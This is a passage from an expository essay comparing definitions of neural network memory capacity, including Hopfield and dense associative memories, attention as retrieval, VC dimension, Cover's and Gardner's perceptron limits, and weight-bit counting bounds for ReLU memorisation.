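so the network has to settle somewhere. Ideally each stored pattern lies at the bottom of a valley in this energy. The starting states that lead to a pattern form its basin of attraction. Other valleys exist too. Some lie at blends of three patterns that agree with each of the three on about three quarters of the bits.

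### Crosstalk

Suppose that the network is exactly in the state $\xi^1$. The input to unit $i$ is then

$$h_i=\xi_i^1+\frac1N\sum_{\mu=2}^{K}\sum_{j}\xi_i^\mu\xi_j^\mu\xi_j^1.$$

The first term is the correct value. The second, the crosstalk, comes from all the other patterns. If the patterns are random, the double sum has about $NK$ terms that are +1 or −1 like coin tosses, so its variance is about $NK$. Dividing the sum by $N$ brings the variance down to $K/N$. The bit is unstable only if the crosstalk has the opposite sign to $\xi_i^1$ and is larger than 1. Since the crosstalk is close to Gaussian, this happens with probability

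$$P=\frac12\left[1-\mathrm{erf}\sqrt{\frac{N}{2K}}\right].$$

With 72 patterns on 1,000 units, the crosstalk has a standard deviation of 0.27 and about one bit in 10,000 is unstable, so roughly one pattern in ten contains an unstable bit. With 138 patterns, the standard deviation is 0.37 and a typical pattern has three or four unstable bits.

Damage to the cue weakens the signal but leaves the crosstalk about as strong as before. If a share $\rho$ of the bits is wrong, the signal falls from 1 to $1-2\rho$. With 72 stored patterns and 200 wrong bits out of 1,000, the signal is 0.6, more than twice the standard deviation of the crosstalk. Updating every unit once would leave about 13 wrong bits, and the next round would start with a much stronger signal.

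### How many errors are acceptable

For large $N$, the probability $P$ falls roughly as $e^{-N/2K}$. Getting all $N$ bits of a pattern right requires $P$ below about $1/N$, which gives a capacity of $N/(2\ln N)$. Getting every bit of every pattern right requires $P$ below about $1/(NK)$, which halves the capacity. *The capacity of the Hopfield associative memory* (1987) proves both limits.

These results seemed to contradict Hopfield, who had concluded from simulations that the network could store between $0.1N$ and $0.2N$ patterns. Amit, Gutfreund and Sompolinsky (1985), in *Storing Infinite Numbers of Patterns in a Spin-Glass Model of Neural Networks*, showed that the difference lay in the tolerance for errors. They used methods from the physics of disordered magnets to calculate where the network settles. With $\alpha=K/N$ small, the average share of wrong bits in the final state is

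$$\sqrt{\frac{\alpha}{2\pi}}\;e^{-1/(2\alpha)}.$$

The share of wrong bits is less than 0.1 per cent at $\alpha=0.1$ and rises to about 1.5 per cent at $\alpha\approx0.138$. Beyond that point the network has no stable state near any of the patterns, so recall fails abruptly.

| Success criterion | Capacity | With 1,000 units |
|---|---|---|
| Every bit of every pattern correct | $N/(4\ln N)$ | 36 |
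| Every bit correct in most patterns | $N/(2\ln N)$ | 72 |
| About 1.5 per cent of bits wrong | $0.138N$ | 138 |

The collapse happens as an avalanche, in which each wrong bit weakens the signal to the others and can cause more of them to flip. As Hertz and colleagues explain, only 0.37 per cent of the bits are unstable at first when $K=0.138N$, but about 1.6 per cent have flipped by the time the network settles. Checking only whether the patterns are stable at first would therefore overestimate capacity, because at $K=0.185N$ only 1 per cent of the bits are initially unstable, yet the memory is useless.

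The figure of 0.138 comes from a non-rigorous method. *On a model of associative memory with huge storage capacity* (Demircigil, Heusel and colleagues, 2017) reports that later proofs confirmed that capacity grows in proportion to $N$ when small errors are allowed, though with smaller constants.

The network stores 138 patterns of 1,000 random bits each, or 138,000 bits. It has 499,500 distinct weights, because $w_{ij}=w_{ji}$, so it stores about 0.28 bits per weight. Allowing for the wrong bits, whose positions are unknown, lowers this to about 0.25. A better rule for setting the weights can increase the number of patterns, up to Gardner's limit of $2N$ random patterns if they only have to be stable.

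### Why stability is not enough

Patterns can be stable without the network being able to restore them. Hertz and colleagues consider $N$ patterns that are all perpendicular to one another, so there is no crosstalk. The outer-product rule then connects each unit only to itself. This makes every state stable, including the $N$ patterns, so the network returns any damaged cue unchanged.

A useful definition of pattern capacity requires each pattern to have a basin of attraction, so that the network can restore the pattern from a damaged version. The other definitions do not test this recovery. A network can fit a training set exactly and still give a wrong answer for an input that differs from a training example in one bit. Recall scores involve no stored pattern that could correct the network's state.

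Chou (1987), in *The Capacity of the Kanerva Associative Memory is Exponential*, builds this requirement into the definition. Capacity is the largest number of patterns that the memory can reliably retrieve from any cue within a given distance. If a share $\delta$ of the bits may be wrong, every pattern needs a ball of surrounding states to itself, and only $2^N$ states exist. For large $N$ this limits any associative memory to about

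$$2^{(1-h(\delta))N}$$

patterns, where $h(\delta)$ is the entropy in bits of a coin that lands heads with probability $\delta$. With 10 per cent of the bits wrong, the limit is about $2^{0.53N}$. Chou showed that a design by Pentti Kanerva can reach this rate of growth.

The Hopfield network stays far below this limit, but its basins of attraction are wide. Komlos and Paturi (1988), in *Convergence Results in an Associative Memory Model*, proved that when the network stores fewer than $N/(4\ln N)$ random patterns, it can correct a number of errors proportional to $N$, wherever in the pattern they occur.

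### Steeper energy functions

The energy of the Hopfield network can also be written as a sum over patterns,

$$E=-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{\mu=1}^{K}(\xi^\mu\cdot s)^2,$$

where the overlap $\xi^\mu\cdot s$ is the number of matching bits minus the number of mismatches. With 1,000 units, the overlap is 1,000 for the correct pattern and typically about 32 in size for an unrelated one. Squaring gives 1,000,000 and about 1,000, so 1,000 unrelated patterns contribute as much to the energy as the correct one does.

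Krotov and Hopfield (2016), in *Dense Associative Memory for Pattern Recognition*, replaced the square with a higher power:

$$E=-\sum_{\mu=1}^{K}F(\xi^\mu\cdot s),\qquad F(x)=x^n.$$

Each unit takes whichever of its two values gives the lower energy. At $n=4$, the correct pattern contributes $10^{12}$ and an unrelated one only about a million. The same crosstalk argument as before then gives the capacity. Flipping one bit of a stored pattern changes the correct pattern's contribution by about $2nN^{n-1}$, while the other patterns add noise of variance $4n^2(2n-3)!!\,KN^{n-1}$. (The double factorial means $1\cdot3\cdot5\cdots(2n-3)$.) Relative to the signal, the variance is

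$$(2n-3)!!\,\frac{K}{N^{n-1}},$$

which for $n=2$ is the familiar $K/N$. Capacity therefore grows as $N^{n-1}$ if a few errors are acceptable. For recall without errors it is

$$K\approx\frac{N^{n-1}}{2(2n-3)!!\,\ln N}.$$

With 1,000 units, the formula gives 72 patterns at $n=2$, about 24,000 at $n=3$ and about 4.8 million at $n=4$. Demircigil and colleagues proved it for a closely related model.

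Krotov and Hopfield also give a small example using XOR, a function that a single threshold unit can't compute. They stored the four lines of its truth table in a network of three units, two for the inputs and one for the output. With $n=2$, all eight states have the same energy, so the energy doesn't determine the output. With $n=3$, the correct output always has the lower energy, even though the network stores more patterns than it has units.

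Demircigil and colleagues went on to $F(x)=e^x$ and proved that capacity becomes exponential in $N$. If a random share $\rho$ of the cue's bits is wrong, updating each unit once corrects them all with high probability, provided that there are fewer than about $e^{\alpha N}$ patterns, where

$$\alpha<\frac14\Big[(2-2\rho)\ln(2-2\rho)+2\rho\ln(2\rho)\Big].$$

With intact cues, the limit is $2^{N/2}$ patterns. With 10 per cent of the bits wrong, it is about $2^{0.27N}$, or roughly 98 million patterns for 100 units if the formula holds at that size. The exponent is exactly half the exponent in Chou's limit for the same share of errors, but Chou's definition covers every cue within the given distance, while this result covers only randomly damaged cues.

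Capacity also depends on whether the patterns are sparse, with few active units. *On associative neural networks for sparse patterns with huge capacities* (2026) combines sparse patterns with higher-order interactions. For interactions of order $n$, it gives the natural scale of storage as $N^n/(\ln N)^n$ patterns, compared with $N^{n-1}$ for ordinary random patterns. A sparse pattern carries less information, so the gain in bits is smaller than the gain in patterns.

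### Attention as retrieval

Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues (2020), in *Hopfield Networks is All You Need*, extended the exponential model to patterns and states made of real numbers. If the columns of a matrix $\mathbf{X}$ are the stored patterns, the new state is

$$\mathbf{s}^{\text{new}}=\mathbf{X}\,\mathrm{softmax}(\beta\,\mathbf{X}^T\mathbf{s}).$$

The softmax function turns the overlaps between the state and the patterns into positive weights that add up to 1. A pattern's weight grows exponentially with its overlap, and $\beta$ controls how strongly the largest overlap dominates. The new state is the weighted average of the patterns. If one pattern is much closer to the cue than the others, it receives nearly all the weight, and a single update retrieves it.

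Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, use the same formula in their attention mechanism. The state is the query, the stored patterns are the keys, and the result passes through one more matrix of weights. In self-attention, the network computes the keys from the text it is processing, so the stored patterns are part of its current activity and disappear with the text. The trained weights determine only how the network turns text into queries and keys.

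Ramsauer and colleagues proved that the number of random patterns such a memory can store grows at least exponentially with their dimension. This bound is weak at small sizes. In their two worked examples, with 20 and 75 dimensions, it is about 7 and 11 patterns. When stored patterns lie close together, the update settles on an average of several or all of them. The attention heads in the transformers they examined mostly did this, averaging over all patterns in the first layers and over subsets in later ones. Even for well-separated patterns, softmax retrieval is only approximate. *Hopfield-Fenchel-Young Networks* (2024) replaces softmax with functions that allow exact retrieval and keep the exponential capacity.

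Lucibello and Mézard (2023), in *The Exponential Capacity of Dense Associative Memories*, calculated sharper limits for large $N$. If the memory holds $e^{\alpha N}$ patterns of $N$ independent Gaussian numbers, a pattern's overlap with itself is about $N$, and its largest overlap with another pattern is about $N\sqrt{2\alpha}$. The two are equal at $\alpha=1/2$, so a memory with a steep enough softmax can retrieve a typical pattern from among up to about $e^{N/2}$ patterns. Retrieving all of them is harder, because some patterns happen to have small values and can overlap more with another pattern than with themselves. Lucibello and Mézard could guarantee retrieval of every pattern only up to about $e^{0.17N}$ patterns.

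For patterns of equal length, capacity increases without limit as the softmax becomes steeper, but the basins of attraction become very small.

Transformers divide the overlaps by $\sqrt N$ before applying softmax, which makes the softmax much less steep. Lucibello and Mézard found that capacity then grows only as $e^{\sqrt N}$ at the usual setting. For $N=64$, a common size for an attention head, this is about 3,000 patterns, whereas $e^{N/2}$ would be about $8\times10^{13}$. Both formulas are for large $N$, so these figures are rough.

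### Memories that keep a list

An obvious objection is that these models store their patterns as an explicit list. Calculating the energy requires the overlap with every pattern, which Lucibello and Mézard acknowledge takes an exponential number of operations. Krotov and Hopfield show that a dense memory is equivalent to a network with one hidden unit per pattern, whose weights are the pattern's bits. The 98 million patterns on 100 units would then require 98 million hidden units and 9.8 billion weights. Hertz and colleagues observe that an ordinary computer program could also keep a list and search it for the closest match.

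I think this objection is right about storage. Higher capacity does not mean more information per weight, even when the patterns are not stored as an explicit list. At $n=3$, a network can store the patterns in weights that each connect three units, and 1,000 units have about 166 million such weights. The 24,000 patterns contain about 24 million bits, or 0.145 bits per weight. The ordinary Hopfield network stores the same number of bits per weight when it holds 72 patterns.

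Storing patterns in an explicit list does not guarantee that a network can retrieve them. With a squared energy function, a network with such a list still fails beyond $0.138N$ patterns because crosstalk from the other patterns obscures the correct one. Pattern capacity measures whether the dynamics can recover the right pattern from a damaged cue, and a steeper energy function improves this recovery. Explicit storage can also use synapses efficiently. *Grandmother cells and the storage capacity of the human brain* compares a 1,000-neuron Hopfield model with a design that gives each memory its own unit. Adding 500 such units doubles the number of memories for the same number of synapses.

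*A Biologically Plausible Dense Associative Memory with Exponential Capacity* (2026) describes a model whose capacity, with a suitable activation function, grows exponentially with the number of hidden units. In earlier designs, capacity was at most proportional to that number. The stored patterns cannot all be arbitrary, because at any fixed precision the weights have too few bits to specify them. The pairwise networks in Hillar's *Robust exponential memory in Hopfield networks* (2014) likewise exceed the usual linear capacity only for special classes of patterns.

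## Whether the definitions measure the same quantity

Two definitions measure the same quantity if the value of one determines the value of the other, at least approximately. Expressive capacity and memorisation capacity are the best candidates, because both describe what an architecture can do as its weights vary.

If an architecture can fit every labelling of some set of $K$ binary inputs, it can compute at least $2^K$ functions, because different labellings require different functions. Its expressive capacity is therefore at least $K$ bits. For example, a threshold unit with 100 inputs can fit any labels on the all-zero input and the 100 inputs that contain a single 1. The bias sets the label of the all-zero input, and each weight then sets the label of one other input. The unit's expressive capacity is therefore at least 101 bits. The actual figure is about 9,476 bits, far above this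 bound.

Any 102 points in 100 dimensions can be divided into two groups whose convex hulls (the smallest convex regions that contain them) overlap. No flat boundary separates such groups, so the unit cannot produce every labelling of more than 101 inputs, and its VC dimension is 101.

### How many functions a VC dimension allows

The Sauer–Shelah lemma, which Norbert Sauer and Saharon Shelah published independently in 1972, covers the other half. If an architecture has VC dimension $d$, the number of functions it can compute on a set of $N$ inputs is at most

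$$\sum_{i=0}^{d}\binom{N}{i}.$$

A collection of functions "shatters" a set of inputs if it produces every labelling of them. A short proof shows that any collection of $M$ functions shatters at least $M$ different sets, counting the empty set.

1. A single function shatters the empty set, so the claim holds for $M=1$.
2. For a larger collection, pick an input $x$ on which the functions disagree. Split the collection into the functions that give 0 on $x$ and those that give 1, and assume that the claim holds for both groups.
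3. Neither group shatters a set containing $x$, because all its functions agree there. The whole collection shatters every set that either group shatters.
4. If both groups shatter the same set, the whole collection also shatters that set with $x$ added. This makes up for counting the set twice, so the total is at least $M$.

If the VC dimension is $d$, no shattered set has more than $d$ inputs, and the sum in the lemma is the number of sets with at most $d$ inputs.

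For $n$ binary inputs, $N=2^n$. As long as $d$ is at least 2, the sum is at most $2^{dn}$. The expressive capacity $C$ therefore satisfies

$$d\le C\le dn.$$

For the threshold unit with 100 inputs, this gives a range of 101 to 10,100 bits, which contains Baldi and Vershynin's range of 4,950 to 10,000 bits for the same unit. The actual capacity is about 9,476 bits. Computing the binomial sum exactly lowers the upper limit to about 9,569 bits, 1 per cent above the actual capacity. A threshold unit therefore has nearly the largest capacity, in bits, that its VC dimension permits.

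The factor of $n$ comes from the $n$ bits needed to identify an input. The class of all functions that give 1 on at most $d$ inputs and 0 everywhere else has VC dimension $d$, but describing one of these functions takes a list of up to $d$ inputs at $n$ bits each. At the other extreme, a threshold network with ten inputs and 1,024 hidden units can compute every Boolean function of its inputs, so its VC dimension and its expressive capacity are both 1,024.

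### Why a count does not give a memorisation capacity

Rearranging the inequality gives $d\ge C/n$, so a large count guarantees a large VC dimension. The network with 100 inputs, 100 hidden threshold units and one output has an expressive capacity of at least 427,800 bits, so it can produce every labelling of some set of at least 4,278 binary inputs. The lemma doesn't identify that set, though, and memorisation capacity requires success on every set that meets the stated condition.

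Vershynin considers the more direct approach of counting the functions that an architecture can produce on $K$ given points. If the count is $2^K$, the architecture can fit any labels on those points. But Vershynin points out that known estimates of this count on finite sets are too loose to show this. Even an estimate within a factor of two would not be enough, because the architecture must produce every labelling.

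Such bounds can be very loose, even for a single threshold unit. Baldi and Vershynin prove that a unit can label any finite set $S$ in at least $2|S|$ ways. For 101 points this guarantees 202 labellings, but a unit with 100 inputs can produce all $2^{101}$ if the points are in general position. The guarantee cannot be higher without a condition on the points, because a unit can label 101 points on a line in exactly 202 ways. For binary inputs, Baldi and Vershynin also prove a lower bound of $(\log_2|S|)^2/16$ bits, but this improves on the $2|S|$ bound only for sets of more than 131,072 inputs.

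The choice of points can matter even more in a network. Baum's construction lets the network with 100 hidden units fit about 10,000 points in general position, so its VC dimension is at least about 10,000. But its memorisation capacity is at most 101 if it must fit any set of distinct points, including points on a line.

### Cover's count of labellings

Instead of requiring every labelling, one can ask what share of them a unit can produce. Thomas Cover answered this in 1965 for a single threshold unit and points in general position. With $n$ inputs and a bias, the number of possible labellings of $m$ points is

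$$L(m,n)=2\sum_{k=0}^{n}\binom{m-1}{k}.$$

The same expression bounds the number of chambers in the space of weights, and the bound is an equality under general position.

The formula follows from adding points one at a time. Every labelling of the first $m-1$ points extends to the new point in at least one way. It extends in both ways if a boundary that produces it can pass through the new point, since a tiny shift then puts the point on either side. Making the boundary pass through a given point uses up one degree of freedom, so $L(m-1,n-1)$ labellings have this property. Therefore

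$$L(m,n)=L(m-1,n)+L(m-1,n-1).$$

For two inputs and a bias, the numbers are:

| Points | Possible labellings | Labellings the unit can produce | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 8 | 100% |
| 4 | 16 | 14 | 88% |
| 5 | 32 | 22 | 69% |
| 6 | 64 | 32 | 50% |
| 12 | 4,096 | 134 | 3% |

The Sauer–Shelah lemma uses only the VC dimension, which is 3 here, and gives upper bounds of 15 labellings for four points and 42 for six. Cover's formula gives lower counts because it uses the geometry of the unit.

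The share of labellings the unit can produce equals the probability of getting at most $n$ heads in $m-1$ tosses of a fair coin. It is exactly one half at $m=2(n+1)$. For large $n$, the share drops from nearly 1 to nearly 0 around that point. With 5 per cent more points than $2(n+1)$, a unit with 100 inputs can still produce about a quarter of the labellings, but a unit with 10,000 inputs can produce fewer than one in a hundred billion. *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy* (2025) defines storage capacity by this sharp transition, which lies at two random labels per weight.

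A large threshold unit therefore has a capacity of about $n$ examples if it must fit every labelling and about $2n$ if it must fit most of them. Authors do not always make clear which they mean. Stojnic (2023), in *Capacity of the treelike sign perceptrons neural networks with one hidden layer*, defines memory capacity in nearly the same words as Vershynin, as the size of the largest dataset a network can fit for any data with certain properties. But the analysis then assumes random data and gives a capacity of $2n$ for a single unit.

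### Gardner's limit

Elizabeth Gardner reached the same figure in the late 1980s, partly in work with Bernard Derrida, by studying the weights. Each labelled example rules out the weight settings that misclassify it. Gardner and Derrida calculated the volume of the remaining settings using the replica method, a non-rigorous technique from statistical physics. *Solution space and storage capacity of fully connected two-layer neural networks* (2024) recounts that they found a capacity of two random labels per weight.

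*Fixed width treelike neural networks capacity analysis* (Stojnic, 2024) gives a later calculation that helps explain the factor of two. Each of the $m$ examples is assigned a random Gaussian number with variance 1. Each number with the wrong sign adds its square, which is the squared distance needed to move it to zero, to a total, while numbers with the correct sign add nothing. Half of the numbers have the wrong sign, so the average is ½ per example and the total is $m/2$. The $n$ weights can offset a total of $n$, so the limit is $m/2=n$, or $m=2n$.

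Gardner's method also covers a stricter task, in which every example must clear the threshold by some margin. If the margin is as large as the typical size of a unit's total, the number of weights needed per example rises from 0.5 to about 1.92, so the capacity falls from 2 labels per weight to about 0.52. Cover's count does not extend to this task because it depends only on which side of the boundary each point lies.

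Mathematicians have proved Gardner and Derrida's formula for zero and positive margins. Huang (2024), in *Capacity threshold for the Ising perceptron*, explains that these proofs rely on convexity, which in effect means that a mixture of two solutions is also a solution. Convexity fails when weights can take only discrete values.

### Binary weights

If the unit has no bias and each of its $n$ weights must be −1 or 1, there are $2^n$ weight settings. Each setting fits $m$ random labels with probability $2^{-m}$, so the average number of settings that fit is $2^{n-m}$, which falls below 1 once $m$ exceeds $n$. Counting functions therefore limits the capacity to one random label per weight.

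The actual capacity is lower, about 0.833 labels per weight, as Krauth and Mézard predicted in 1989. Ding and Sun proved the lower bound in *Capacity lower bound for the Ising perceptron* (2018), and Huang later proved the upper bound, but each proof assumed a numerical condition that had been checked only with ordinary computer arithmetic. Shmalo verified both conditions in *The storage capacity of the Ising perceptron* (2026) using interval arithmetic, which keeps track of every rounding error. This completed the proof and placed the capacity between 0.833078599 and 0.833078600.

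The count overestimates the capacity because it relies on the average number of solutions across datasets. With 10,000 weights and 9,000 random examples, that average is $2^{1000}$, but a typical dataset has no solutions. A few exceptional datasets with enormous numbers of solutions account for the whole average.

The discrepancy disappears if the weighted sum for every example must instead lie within a band around zero, chosen so that a random sum falls inside it half the time. The average number of solutions is still $2^{n-m}$, but the capacity is now one example per weight, so the average number alone does not determine the capacity. Gong and Li (2026), in *Strong freezing in binary perceptron models*, attribute the difference to symmetry. In the band task, reversing the sign of every weight turns one solution into another, so the solutions average to zero. With an ordinary threshold,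 their average is shifted from zero in a direction that depends on the dataset, and the number of solutions varies far more.

Gong and Li also proved that almost all solutions for binary weights are isolated. Getting from a typical solution to any other requires flipping a number of weights proportional to $n$. Even a single flip usually causes errors, because about $\sqrt n$ examples lie close enough to the threshold for the flip to push some of them across. A learning rule that changes a few weights at a time therefore cannot move from one typical solution to another without making errors on the way. The capacity of 0.833 does not reflect this, since it depends only on whether at least one solution exists.

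### Tree-like networks

No formula as simple as Cover's exists for networks with a hidden layer. Exact constants are easier to obtain for a special design, the tree-like committee machine. It divides $n$ inputs equally among $d$ hidden units, and the output unit takes a majority vote of the hidden units. Only the weights into the hidden units are adjustable, so the network has $n$ adjustable weights regardless of $d$.

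Stojnic's first upper bounds on the number of random labels that such networks can fit were 4.02 per weight for three hidden threshold units and 5.77 for five. They replaced bounds of 5.42 and 6.43 that were more than 30 years old. Stojnic (2023), in *Lifted RDT based capacity analysis of the 1-hidden layer treelike sign perceptrons*, lowered the new bounds further. Other papers cover ReLU units and quadratic units, which square their total. The outputs of both kinds of unit are never negative, so a majority vote would be useless. For quadratic units, the output unit instead subtracts half of the hidden outputs from the other half. Stojnic (2024), in *Exact capacity of the wide hidden layer treelike neural networks*, calculated the capacity of very wide networks. The table gives these results in random labels per weight. All are upper bounds except the last row and the value of 2 for a single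 unit.

| Hidden units | Threshold | ReLU | Quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | – |
| 2 | – | 3.81 | 4.07 |
| 3 | 3.43 | – | – |
| 4 | – | 3.07 | 3.66 |
| 5 | 4.03 | – | – |
| 7 | 4.39 | – | – |
| Very many | no finite limit | 2.65 | 3.37 |

If the hidden units pass on their totals unchanged, the capacity stays at exactly 2 for every width, since a sum of weighted sums is one weighted sum. With ReLU and quadratic units, the bounds are highest for two hidden units and then decline. Only threshold units keep gaining capacity as width increases, and they gain it very slowly. According to *Solution space and storage capacity of fully connected two-layer neural networks*, physicists calculated that the capacity per weight with threshold units grows as $\sqrt{\log d}$.

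These networks rank in the opposite order by expressive capacity. Each hidden threshold unit has $n/d$ inputs and a capacity of at most $(n/d)^2$ bits, so the whole tree has at most $n^2/d$ bits, a limit that falls as hidden units are added. With 99 inputs, a single threshold unit has about 9,284 bits, while a tree with three hidden units has at most 3,267. Wide trees of threshold units can fit more random labels than a single unit with the same number of weights, although they compute far fewer functions.

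The two results are compatible because the count covers all $2^{99}$ inputs, while a dataset contains only a few hundred. On a few hundred points, a majority vote among several boundaries can produce labellings that one boundary cannot. A higher count therefore does not imply a higher capacity for random labels, even between networks with the same number of weights.

### Links with pattern capacity

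Cover's result also explains why no choice of weights can make many more than $2N$ random patterns stable in a Hopfield network. For a pattern to be stable, each unit must output its own bit of the pattern when it receives the other $N-1$ bits. With $K$ stored patterns, each unit must therefore label $K$ points correctly using $N-1$ weights.

Xie found a less obvious link. The formula for the number of threshold functions depends on a theorem about random lists of $n$ values, each −1 or 1. Among the weighted combinations of up to $n-1$ such lists, the only lists of −1s and 1s are almost always the originals and their negatives. Nearly every set of $n$ inputs therefore marks a separate crossing point of planes in the space of weights, and there are at least as many chambers as crossing points.

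The theorem also applies to an associative memory that uses the projection rule. Such a memory repeatedly projects its state onto the space of linear combinations of the stored patterns and takes the sign of each entry. Its energy is lowest at the states in this space. With up to $n-1$ random patterns, these states are almost always just the patterns and their negatives. With $n$ patterns, false memories of equally low energy appear.

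One theorem thus implies that a threshold unit with 100 inputs has an expressive capacity of about 9,476 bits, and that a memory of 100 units can store up to 99 patterns without false lowest-energy states. The two numbers still measure different quantities. The number of patterns does not show how much damage to a cue the memory can repair.

### Recall without any choice of functions

Recall differs much more from the other measures. A delay line whose weights are all fixed computes one function, however many units it has, so its expressive capacity is $\log_2 1=0$ bits. It cannot memorise even one labelled example, because it cannot produce both possible labels for a given input. But without noise, a line of $N$ units holds the latest $N$ inputs perfectly, so its linear recall capacity is $N$.

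A network can also compute many functions and fit many examples but recall no past inputs. A feedforward network with 100 inputs and 100 hidden units can compute at least $2^{427{,}800}$ functions and fit about 10,000 examples. If it receives a sequence of independent inputs, its activity contains information only about the current one, so its recall score is zero at every delay of one step or more. Neither the number of functions nor the number of examples implies a minimum recall score, and a recall score doesn't imply a minimum for either number.

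Measuring recall involves training a readout, so the delay line could be said to have adjustable weights after all. If those weights count, and a threshold turns the readout's output into a label, total recall is related to VC dimension in linear networks without noise. The recall scores in such a network add up to $r$, the number of independent directions in which past inputs reach the state. All the states lie in an $r$-dimensional space, so the readout acts as a threshold unit with $r$ inputs, whose VC dimension is $r+1$. For a delay line of 100 units, the recall total is 100 and the VC dimension is 101.

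This connection does not hold when there is noise. In the earlier example of a line that loses a tenth of the signal's power at each step, a small amount of noise reduced the recall total to about 24.6. The readout can still fit any labels on 101 noisy states in general position, because it only needs the states to differ, whether through past inputs or through noise.

### Is exact fitting the stronger definition?

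Renanse and colleagues regard exact fitting as a stronger basis for memory capacity than either the count of functions or the Fisher measure.

Ranking fitting above counting is partly justified. A network that can fit every labelling of $K$ binary inputs can compute at least $2^K$ functions, while a large count guarantees success only on some unidentified set of inputs, so exact fitting is in this sense the stronger guarantee. But it does not determine the count. A VC dimension of 101 is compatible with any expressive capacity from 101 to about 9,569 bits, and the tree-like networks show that the two kinds of measure can rank architectures in opposite orders.

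Renanse and colleagues give a less convincing reason. They say that the count does not measure a network's ability to remember past inputs, and that exact fitting does. But training examples are past inputs only in the sense that the network was trained on them. The definition of exact fitting does not put the examples in order or involve any earlier state of the network. A feedforward network that fits 10,000 examples still retains nothing of the previous input when it processes the next one.

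There is even less support for calling the Fisher measure weaker, because neither measure implies anything about the other. The delay line has high Fisher information about its past and no memorisation capacity, while the feedforward network has the opposite combination. The objection that the Fisher measure gives only a sensitivity is fair, since that makes it harder to interpret, but it doesn't make one definition a weaker form of the other.

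They also set recall scores aside because these describe one particular task, and they want a property of the system itself. This second standard conflicts with their first, because fitting labels is also a particular task, so exact fitting should no longer rank highest. In practice, they chose the Fisher measure because Vershynin's proofs depend on ordinary weighted sums and would be hard to extend to networks with matrix states.

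### What each definition takes into account

The definitions differ in what one must specify to determine a capacity. In the table, "random-label capacity" means the limit that Cover and Gardner studied, and "weight precision" means whether restricting the weights to certain values can change the result.

| Definition | Data | Labels | Time | Noise | Weight precision | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
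| Expressive capacity | All binary inputs | None given; counts every achievable assignment | No | No | Yes | No |
| VC dimension | Most favourable set of points | All labellings | No | No | Yes | No |
| Memorisation capacity | Every set that meets a condition | All labellings | No | No | Yes | No |
| Random-label capacity | Random points, or points in general position | Most labellings | No | No, though a margin can allow for it | Yes | No |
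| Linear recall capacity | Random input sequence | None; the target is an earlier input | Yes | Optional | Only through the fixed weights | Readout only |
| Fisher memory curve | Input sequence, which has no effect in linear networks | None | Yes | Essential | Only through the fixed weights | No |
| Pattern capacity | Stored patterns, usually random | None; the target is the pattern | Only while the network settles | Damage to the cue | Yes | Rule for storing the patterns |
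| Stored bits | A particular training set | Only if the dataset has them | No | No | Yes, as part of the trained model | Yes |

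## Counting weights or counting bits

According to some theorems, a ReLU network needs about $K$ weights to fit $K$ labelled points. According to others, it needs only about $\sqrt K$, which is on the order of a thousand for a million points. All of these theorems are correct, because they make different assumptions about the labels, the points and the number of digits in each weight.

### The counting argument

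There are $2^K$ ways to label $K$ points with 0s and 1s. A network with $P$ weights of $b$ bits each has $2^{Pb}$ possible settings, and each setting produces a single labelling of the points. To produce every labelling, the network therefore needs

$$Pb\ge K.$$

This holds for every architecture, activation function and arrangement of the points. For $K=1{,}000{,}000$, a network with 1,000 weights needs about 1,000 bits per weight, and a network with 32-bit weights needs at least 31,250 weights. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) mentions language models whose weights can only be −1, 0 or 1. Such a weight holds $\log_2 3\approx1.58$ bits, so a million labels would take at least 631,000 of them. With 1,000 classes instead of two, each label carries about ten bits, and a million labels need at least 311,000 32-bit weights.

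If designers may also choose the wiring to suit the labels, it stores information too. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2021), in *On the Optimal Memorization Power of ReLU Neural Networks*, count this information by adding the bits needed to identify the two units each weight connects. The largest possible $K$ is then of order $P(b+\log P)$.

### Packing labels into digits

The inequality leaves open whether a network can make use of all the bits in a very long weight. Vardi and colleagues showed that deep ReLU networks can. If the points are at least $\delta$ apart and the labels come from a finite list, about $\sqrt K$ weights of about $\sqrt K$ bits each are enough, apart from logarithmic factors. (Sejun Park, Lee, Yun and Shin had been the first to get below $K$ weights, with about $K^{2/3}$.)

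Take a million points in a ball of radius 1 in 100 dimensions, at least 0.1 apart, with labels 0 and 1. The construction works as follows:

1. **Project the points onto a line.** A random direction rarely brings a given pair of points close together, and there are only about $K^2/2$ pairs, so some direction keeps all the pairs apart. The network then stretches the line until neighbouring points are at least 2 apart. In the example, the positions run from 0 to about $1.8\times10^{15}$, so the whole-number part of a position takes 51 bits.
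2. **Pack the data into long numbers.** Sort the points along the line and cut them into groups of about $\sqrt K$. For each group, write all the positions one after another as one long binary number, and all the labels as another. With 1,000 groups of 1,000 points, the first number has 51,000 digits and the second has 1,000. These numbers become weights.
3. **Find the right group.** Given an input's position, part of the network outputs the two long numbers for its group. The function it computes is flat across each group and changes only in the gaps between groups. ReLU networks can compute any such function made of connected straight pieces, and this one has about two bends per group, so the number of weights it takes is proportional to the number of groups.
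4. **Extract the label.** Doubling the binary fraction 0.101 gives 1.01, which moves the leading digit in front of the point. A few ReLU units can detect that digit, subtract it and pass the remainder, 0.01, to the next layers. After 51 such steps, the network has read the position of the group's first point. If this matches the input's position, the network passes on the first label, and otherwise it passes on 0. It repeats this for every point in the group and adds up the results. Only one position can match, so the sum is the correct label.

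No layer has more than 12 units, so nearly all of the network's size comes from its depth. Vardi and colleagues make the groups somewhat smaller than $\sqrt K$, because an extra point in a group adds about $\log K$ layers of reading, while an extra group adds only a few layers. Threshold units could not be used in the extraction, because they output only 0 or 1 and would lose the remainder.

The construction reduces the number of weights by putting many labels into each one, but it still needs at least as many bits as the counting argument requires. In the example it stores far more, because each one-bit label comes with a 51-bit position that serves as its address. These addresses are one source of the logarithmic factors.

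### Why the square root is the limit

Using even more bits per weight would not reduce the number of weights much further. Goldberg and Jerrum proved in 1995 that the VC dimension of a ReLU network with $P$ weights is at most of order $P^2$, even if the weights are real numbers with unlimited precision. As long as the same units stay active, the output for a fixed input is a polynomial in the weights. A limited number of polynomials in $P$ variables can produce only a limited number of sign combinations, however precise the variables are. Fitting every labelling of $K$ points therefore takes at least on the order of $\sqrt K$ weights, and Vardi and colleagues come within a factor of about $\sqrt{\log K}$ of this minimum.

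The construction works for every separated set of points, not just the most favourable one. The VC dimension of deep ReLU networks therefore matches their memorisation capacity for separated data up to logarithmic factors, which Vardi and colleagues found surprising.

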